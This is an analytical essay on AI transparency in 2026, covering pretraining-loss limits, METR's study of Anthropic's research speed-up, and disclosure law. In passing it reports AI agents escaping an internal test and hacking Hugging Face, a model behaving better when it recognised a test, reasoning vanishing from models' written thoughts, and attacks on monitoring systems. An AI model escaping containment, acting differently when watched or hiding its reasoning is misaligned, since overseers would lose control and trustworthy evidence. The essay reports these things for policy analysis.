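Ivanov estimated how much a limit on pretraining loss would slow AI progress. He predicted the capability scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models from their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If that also held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. His 95% interval for the speed under such a limit was 35% to 75% of the usual rate.

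The leading companies might do better than that under a limit. OpenAI gained 22 points in about a year, between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. But large-scale RL was new then, and OpenAI may not be able to repeat those gains. A limit might also push companies to put more effort into RL, which Ivanov's data can't show because none of the developers he studied was under one.

Kaplan also objected that companies could make their loss look worse without making their models worse, for example by changing how they end a training run or by training for a goal other than predicting the next token. They wouldn't have to cheat deliberately, since any company near the limit would have a reason to prefer such methods. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a worse figure would do a company almost no commercial harm. A company that wanted to look weaker on capability tests would have to sell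 a worse product or lie about the results.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gave the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick immediately, but they would find it harder to decide whether an unusual tokenizer or training goal was a trick. Pachocki didn't name anyone in his post to make that decision.

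His remaining objection is that a limit could make AI more dangerous, because companies would turn to smaller pretrained models and much more RL. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and if one of them accidentally rewards bad behaviour, intense training will strengthen that behaviour. Kaplan linked some recent safety incidents to faulty environments.

He supported this with scores from an automated audit of four models that had gone through the same round of later training. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so models with stronger pretraining behaved better.

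Kaplan called the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, and might have behaved better for that reason. The comparison suggests that a strong pretrained model is easier to train well. But it varied the pretrained model rather than the amount of RL, so it doesn't test his fear of a small model with much heavier RL.

However, lower loss could make models harder to monitor. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write before answering, and OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing any. Kaplan acknowledged this, but argued that the models doing the monitoring would improve too, and judged unrestricted RL the greater danger. That judgement can't be settled from either company's figures.

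Larsen and colleagues warned that, under many kinds of limit, researchers would keep finding better training methods that companies could not use. Capability could then jump if a company broke the limit or everyone relaxed it. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Lorica (2026) reported in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic shared this concern.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless supported Pachocki's proposal, though they preferred to limit new pretraining methods as well. They thought a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set, which would solve the problem of comparing companies. They also argued that failing to cover RL makes a limit on loss incomplete rather than harmful, because developers could add other limits later. This answers Kaplan's main objection well, but it is less convincing against his warning about heavier RL, because an incomplete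 limit might do harm before anyone improved it.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a general capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research. Outside evaluators based at each company would check the results on internal models. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so their positions are closer than the argument over loss suggests. A joint limit of either kind could raise questions under competition law, though companies could avoid some of them by adopting limits individually.

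### What an outside planner could learn

Some people had suspected since 2024 that pretraining was running out of improvements. The flat part of OpenAI's curve shows that they were partly right about OpenAI, but anyone who planned on it staying flat was wrong. OpenAI's staff would have seen the change by early 2026. Outsiders would have needed several more figures to tell a new trend from one good model, but if OpenAI had published promptly, they could have noticed it by the summer rather than in late November.

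Legislators learned that a limit based only on loss would have treated GPT-4.5 as more advanced than o3. Before December they could have guessed that RL made loss unreliable, but they had no figures from a leading company showing how unreliable it was.

The companies withheld information people would need to explain the curves. Raschka wanted to see loss plotted against the computing power used in training, which would show whether a better result came from better methods or more computing power. Sam McCandlish only partly answered this for Anthropic when he said that most of the year's Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders also cannot inspect OpenAI's test code to see whether it favours newer models.

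The curves also cover only past training. A student or funder planning for 2028 would gain more if each company published the loss it expects its next few models to reach, with a probability for each prediction. Companies already make such predictions before spending large sums on training, and outsiders could score the predictions within months.

The curves were less useful for working out who was ahead, because the companies measured loss on different texts. That may have made them safer to publish, since close rivals in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues cut back on safety when they learn each other's positions. Kaplan's capability scores were more informative. Astra scored 176.4, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 186.3 for Anthropic's strongest internal model. Even these scores were not fully comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration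 and OpenAI's as released to the public. Anthropic also had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

### Did OpenAI's disclosure prompt Anthropic's?

Kaplan's post is direct evidence that Pachocki's post prompted Anthropic to publish its curve. Writing 12 days after Pachocki, Kaplan praised the earlier post as a valuable contribution and described Anthropic's curve as a response in kind. Anthropic had trained models for more than three years without publishing such a curve, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

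Anthropic was also under pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!", and Ajeya Cotra hoped that other companies would do the same. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its figures or explain why loss was a poor measure. Anthropic did both four days later. This resembles unravelling, in which one company's disclosure makes another's silence look worse. After OpenAI's post, readers would also have found it hard to believe that Anthropic had no such figures, so they would have taken continued silence as a choice.

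But Anthropic had another reason to publish. Kaplan wanted to persuade people that a limit on loss would fail, and some of his best evidence was that the three Sonnet models had almost identical losses. He would have struggled to argue this as well if Anthropic had kept its losses secret. The influence also went both ways, since Pachocki linked to Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing down when he explained why shared safety measures were urgent.

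Mowshowitz had called on Google to publish its losses too, and 机器之心 reported another such call after Kaplan's post. If Google published them without a rival proposal to argue against, that would be stronger evidence that one company's disclosure can lead another to disclose.

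## Can outside evaluators stand in for public disclosure?

The loss curves showed how fast pretraining was improving at OpenAI and Anthropic, but not how much of the improvement came from AI. Working that out requires data that companies rarely publish, such as how much computing power goes into each kind of research. A company that won't publish such data can let an outside evaluator study it, but the public then reads the evaluator's conclusions without some of the evidence.

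### What the company may remove

METR published its current approach to risk assessment in October 2026 and applied it to its study of AI research acceleration at Anthropic. Under those terms, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. According to Brinsa, METR also kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

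Anthropic had more control over some of METR's earlier work. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR then approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes without altering their conclusions.

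If companies can veto reviews, the published ones are harder to interpret even when no veto is used, because readers can't tell whether others were blocked. If evaluators wrote ten reviews and companies vetoed the four most critical, readers would see six fairly favourable ones, and each could truthfully carry a note that the company had removed nothing from it.

An evaluator's right to report redactions helps readers decide how much weight to give a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from gaps noted in the text. METR's November assessment of Anthropic states that most of the important evidence was missing. Without these statements, readers might have trusted both reports equally.

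However, if a company declines to give the evaluator a document, there is nothing to redact, so readers also need to know which requests the company refused.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the Anthropic study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

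METR got much more access than outsiders usually do. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each area, and benchmark scores for internal models. Anthropic also shared its forecasts of a future model's measurements and its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR also looked at headcount and how much employees used AI.

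One of the most useful pieces of information was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Some models never reach the public, so they have no release date. With the internal dates, METR could put them on the same timeline as released models and see whether progress had sped up.

Brinsa writes that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. Lorica notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. METR's staff didn't try the unreleased models themselves, but they hadn't asked to. They worked from records and interviews, so they could check one set of figures against another but could easily have missed a problem that appeared in neither.

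METR's September test of Opus 5.5 had the opposite strengths. METR could use the model for ten business days and gave it five of METR's own tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR could see directly what the model could do, but a test of one model can't show how fast a whole company is moving.

### How much faster, and how much of it is AI

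METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. At the rates METR considered plausible, a year of work would produce between about 16 months and three years of progress at the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

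| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising) |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include. The results also depend on assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks. If a model used to solve the easiest half of a set of problems and now solves the easiest three quarters, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the extra problems are. METR tried several assumptions, and most fitted the data about equally well.

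Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR gave for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise and mean that Anthropic had sped up less than the main analysis suggests. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make its later progress look faster.

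The index alone would therefore be weak evidence that progress had doubled. METR also based its judgement on evidence that the public can't see.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. That figure is AI's share of the increase in the rate of progress, not its share of the research. If the rate had risen from 1 to 2, for example, it would have risen only to 1.2 without AI.

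Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. The staff's twelvefold productivity estimate came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

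An outside analyst reached a lower figure for AI's share. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put it below 50%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli used a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

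If AI doubled the amount of labour and nothing else changed, progress would be about 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubled its research computing power, progress would be twice as fast, and the extra labour alone would account for less than half of the increase.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI's contribution, because the company might not have bought the extra computing power if AI hadn't given its researchers more experiments to run. But it matters for policy. Tadepalli concluded that the lower share strengthens the case for rules restricting computing power for research, since such rules could slow progress even if AI kept improving at writing code.

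METR's finding about training compute doesn't necessarily answer Tadepalli, because experiments need compute too. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can see METR's conclusion that there were no obvious obstacles to further acceleration over the next year, but not the evidence that might show whether compute will soon become an obstacle.

### Why Anthropic redacted the evidence

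Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and a co-founder, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". To reduce that reliance, it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This was difficult because clearly describing some of the redactions would have revealed the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

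Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a measurement showing which kind of AI assistance speeds up research most would be useful to a rival and could make the race more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's profits, and the terms let it redact any non-public information, whether or not a rival could use it. Readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped other developers.

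Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He took METR to be implying that it had published only the arguments it was allowed to make, and that its full case was stronger. But METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Someone else who saw all of it might reach a different conclusion.

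### Two versions of one risk report

METR also reviewed Anthropic's second public risk report, which was published on 14 August and covered February to July. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its models had outgrown its best tests.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it allowed that the speedup might have reached 2. METR calculated 1.97, which differs from 2 by far less than the uncertainty in either figure.

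The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. As Cotra describes the version in force since July, "dramatic acceleration" begins when overall capabilities are progressing, or are about to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than extra computing power or other resources.

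The policy measures progress in capabilities, while the sentence in the risk report was about the speed of research. But a reader who knew the policy could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" as a sign that Anthropic was still below a threshold. The same reader would have learned from the private wording that the company wasn't sure.

METR thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July might have crossed its early warning threshold, but it agreed with the company that the models' catastrophic risks were low. An early warning is most useful before the danger is serious, so METR could accept Anthropic's judgement of the risk and still think the public should have heard how close the company might be.

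This comparison is the best evidence that evaluators can reveal what public disclosure had left out. Readers of the public version alone could not have known that Anthropic was less certain in private. But METR published its review on 5 November, almost 12 weeks after the risk report came out, and Anthropic had released new models in the meantime.

METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February report had been more limited. That report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR said it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

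### When to trust a conclusion without the evidence

Cotra thinks outside scientists will usually have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying about what it saw, but shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. She thinks they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view. Otherwise it is very hard for anyone to tell good evaluators from bad ones, and easier for companies to choose friendly evaluators.

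Cotra considers METR's August investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident a fairly good example of what is possible. METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra thinks someone who reads the report carefully can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Readers of the study of Anthropic can't do the same, because most of the important evidence is missing and the experts who saw it found it ambiguous.

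How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to do. The imaginary funder of safety research gained 2.2 from a message that was right 80% of the time. If the funder trusted an evaluator's conclusion only 70% because nobody else could check the evidence, the gain would fall to 1.3, which is still much better than nothing. But a scientist who wants to know whether METR interpreted the data correctly gains very little from the conclusion alone.

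METR's finances give it some independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donors fund METR and that it doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could easily survive losing free access to a company's models.

Losing access would hurt METR much more, because it can't study a company's internal data without permission, and a company annoyed by one report can refuse to take part in the next. An evaluator might soften its criticism to avoid this, even without being threatened. METR's record is encouraging. In May it found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and three months later Anthropic gave METR much greater access. But this is one company's response to one review, and Anthropic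 had reasons to want a respected evaluator's attention.

Readers can give more weight to findings that a company would rather not publish. Anthropic may not have disliked METR's main finding. Chan and Huamani note that METR did its study while Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest share offering ever, and many investors would be pleased to hear that progress had doubled. METR's judgement that Anthropic might have crossed its early warning threshold in July is more awkward for the company, because it cast doubt on what Anthropic had told the public.

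Donors can create pressure in the other direction. People who give money to METR because they worry about AI may prefer alarming results. That preference probably didn't determine METR's conclusion about Anthropic, since METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, but readers have to consider the possibility of donor influence when judging any evaluator.

Disagreement among evaluators is useful if they publish it. METR disclosed that its team wasn't unanimous about the doubling. One of its researchers, Kwa (2026), had published a personal estimate in July. It was based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no longer than necessary. With those assumptions and standard economic ones, every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled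 researchers' output.

Kwa warned readers that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. The estimate may well be too high, since AI can easily write more code than a task needs. But critics can see which assumption to dispute, which they can't do for the redacted parts of METR's assessment.

A second evaluator would help even if the evidence stayed secret. Suppose two evaluators answer a yes-or-no question about a company, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and they give the same answer, that answer is right 94% of the time. But evaluators of the same company often rely on the same data. If misleading data accounts for half of each evaluator's mistakes and always misleads both of them, the figure falls to 86%. A second evaluator therefore helps most when it can request different data.

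Many people now depend on METR. Several forecasters changed their dates because of its November assessment, so if METR was wrong, they were all wrong too. The outside auditors that companies promised under the White House Accord could reduce this problem if they publish their findings.

An evaluator would need only about a dozen full-time people to repeat the Anthropic study every quarter at five companies. Companies may worry about security more than staffing, because each new evaluator could leak their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and someone later probed METR's systems, although METR believes no sensitive information escaped.

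### Evaluators who stay inside the company

In his September essay, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would have continuing access to a company, rather than a few weeks' access at a time. They would check whether the company was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the processes used to train them.

Short placements have already produced useful results. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had obtained similar results at OpenAI. Findings like these require less trust than an estimate of research speed, because the company can repeat the attack and see whether it works.

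An evaluator who works inside a company for years should also be better than a visiting one at noticing missing information, because they might hear at a meeting about a document that a visitor might not know to ask for. They should be able to raise problems sooner too. If they read a draft risk report, they could point out before publication that the private estimate was less certain than the public one.

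Evaluators with permanent access to a company may come to share the assumptions of the staff they see every day, or hope to work there later. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but each company would then worry that they could carry its secrets to a rival.

The larger problem is that giving evaluators access doesn't give the public any. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but in the United States their findings about individual banks are generally confidential. The Federal Reserve separately publishes the results of stress tests, which estimate how each large bank would cope with a severe recession. An AI company could copy the confidential supervision without the published tests, and the public would then know only that someone was evaluating the company.

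The role Amodei describes also covers safety practices more than beliefs. An evaluator could confirm that Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model for research, but that wouldn't tell anyone when the company expects AI to automate its research or why it considers its strategy wise. Cotra has a related concern about the discussion of embedded evaluators. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should therefore concentrate on producing and publishing evidence.

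### A subpoena for the full record

The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require it to hand over documents or give testimony. Mowshowitz endorsed the idea and suggested that Congress should want to see METR's full report and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know.

A subpoena would overcome the main weakness of METR's arrangement, because Anthropic couldn't simply decline a request or end the relationship. It could also cover information that safety evaluators might not collect, such as internal forecasts and the arguments for the company's strategy. Legislators could then decide whether the redacted details were as sensitive as Anthropic said, and ask other experts to interpret the evidence that METR found ambiguous.

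The public might still learn very little. If a committee examined the documents in private, readers would have to trust its members instead of METR, and most legislators know much less about AI research than METR does. If the committee published everything, rivals could read about Anthropic's most effective methods and speed up their own work, as the company fears. The committee would probably need technical advisers to separate evidence about risk from instructions for faster research, which is much the same redaction problem METR faced.

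A subpoena also shows a company at only one point in time. METR's study described Anthropic in October, and the company's November model was already considerably stronger. Congress would have to keep asking to stay informed, whereas an embedded evaluator could follow changes as they happened.

Companies might also become less open. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, and its rivals would notice if the main result was a demand for all its documents. They might refuse similar studies, or stop writing down estimates that could embarrass them. Congress could reduce this risk by sending the same demand to every frontier company, including any that had kept evaluators out.

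## What does the law make companies disclose, and to whom?

A government can demand company records that evaluators can see only with the company's permission. By December 2026, disclosure laws for frontier AI were in force in California and the European Union (EU). New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States had no general federal law on AI.

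### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. Each company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model.

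A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This comes close to requiring an update, but the law sets no standard for the justification, so a company could write that it had simplified its policy without saying what it had learned.

Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal models. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries. Starting in 2027, the office will produce a yearly report on safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to report anything about the summaries. The public therefore learns least about internal models, which it already knows least about. *What Should Frontier AI Developers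 Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law doesn't specify which facts about internal models a company must include.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, as they did with METR's report on Anthropic, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to tell them whether the missing information matters.

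SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban would be hard to enforce. For example, the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differ, but a prosecutor would have to show that the public wording was materially misleading about catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could answer that its central private estimate of the research speed-up was also below twofold.

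The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company with these duties. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

Companies can also face a penalty for breaking their own frameworks. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said its framework's wording was ambiguous. Penalties make published promises more credible, but they also give companies a reason to write vague ones.

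### An incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why state law arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. California, New York and Illinois all define four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe.

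The fourth kind of incident is one where a model uses deception to undermine its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce that behaviour don't count. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met some of these conditions, but doubted that they met all of them. They objected that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased risk without the information a report is supposed to provide.

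A California official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later said that the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a reasonable aim, but outsiders learned far more about AI from this incident than they would have from an ordinary data breach. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the incident (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

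Even when an incident is reportable, the company must give only the date, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI could have supplied all of this without explaining how hard the test environment was to escape or how long its staff took to notice.

At the same hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but not whether it has sent its quarterly summaries.

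*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the general approach, in which the law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the state verifies their claims. It argues that companies understand the technology best, and that legislators can use the evidence to write better laws. Verification is the weak point, because SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required one every year.

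### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes several parts of it stricter. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. They must also file a statement listing their owners, including anyone with a stake of 5% or more if the company is private.

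The RAISE Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could, for example, require companies to say which internal models they are using for research. It would have a weaker legal case for demanding a company's whole business strategy, because its power is limited to information that helps safety and transparency.

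Illinois will be the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The federal government may try to stop some of these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

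### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It places extra duties on companies whose models have "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can follow an official code of practice or show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

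The code requires companies to explain more of their reasoning than the American laws do. Before putting a model on the market, a company must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) requires the company to justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold.

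The code also requires forecasts. A company divides the risks it tracks into tiers, and must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. An outsider could learn a lot from these estimates, but the full documents go only to the AI Office. Companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

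| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Public documents** | Safety framework, reasons for changing it, and a report on each new frontier model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary |
| **Confidential filings** | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal models | The same | Full framework, and a model report before release |
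| **Who receives them** | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

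The law firm BCLP describes the code's deadlines for reporting incidents. A serious cybersecurity breach counts as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so the code fits the Hugging Face incident better than SB 53 does. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied.

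The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents anyway. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that the office was still studying their answers and might open formal investigations that month. Such investigations would be an early test of whether the Act covers internal models.

### The federal government's private arrangements

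In June 2026, a presidential order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare argued in October that the framework had become a licensing system in practice, because officials had also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose how the framework worked.

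Outsiders therefore can't tell what the companies have agreed to show officials. Access to a model would let the government test the model's current capabilities, but wouldn't by itself show what the company expects from its next model.

In September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had until the end of the month to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards. None of these deadlines is for publishing anything.

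### Demands after something goes wrong

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

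The FTC generally has to keep documents it obtains this way confidential. The public might learn their contents if the agency brings a case, but the case would focus on whether the companies had misled or harmed consumers. A company's private forecast would matter mainly if it contradicted something the company had told its customers.

On 10 August, House Democrats sent letters to OpenAI, with 29 signatures, and Anthropic, with 22. They asked how the agents had escaped, what safeguards the companies had introduced since, and whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

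The letters contained 23 questions and set a deadline of 24 August. But the Democrats were in the minority, and Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026) notes that minority members can't issue subpoenas or call hearings. Mission Local reported in September that Congress's demands for OpenAI's records had achieved little.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation into the OpenAI incident. Like the FTC, he can demand documents, but he doesn't have to publish them.

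Private lawsuits sometimes reveal reasoning that regulators haven't asked for. After Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, the company published old emails to defend itself. In one from January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. The public learned about this strategic belief eight years later.

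### What a company must tell investors

An S-1 must describe a company's business, finances and main risks. It must also discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's results. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size, so a 5% chance of losing $40 billion could be material.

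Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading S-1 even if the company made an honest mistake. Opinions get more protection, since an honest opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. If a company writes that it believes its models are safe, it may have to disclose that its safety team disagreed. Among American rules, this comes closest to making companies reveal their reasoning.

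A 1995 US law usually protects a listed company from investor lawsuits over a failed forecast if the company clearly labelled the forecast and included meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, although courts may still consider the warnings. A company's lawyers are therefore likely to discourage detailed forecasts during the offering, when the public is most interested in its plans. Once its shares are trading, the company can publish such forecasts with less legal risk.

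Securities law can lead companies to reveal more about their expectations. By warning about dramatic acceleration in its S-1, Anthropic disclosed something about its expectations that it hadn't made clear in its August risk report. But it gave no probability or date, and the rules on risk factors don't require either. Anthropic also advertised a $30 trillion market, which indicates how large it thinks the opportunity is, but not when or whether it expects to reach it.

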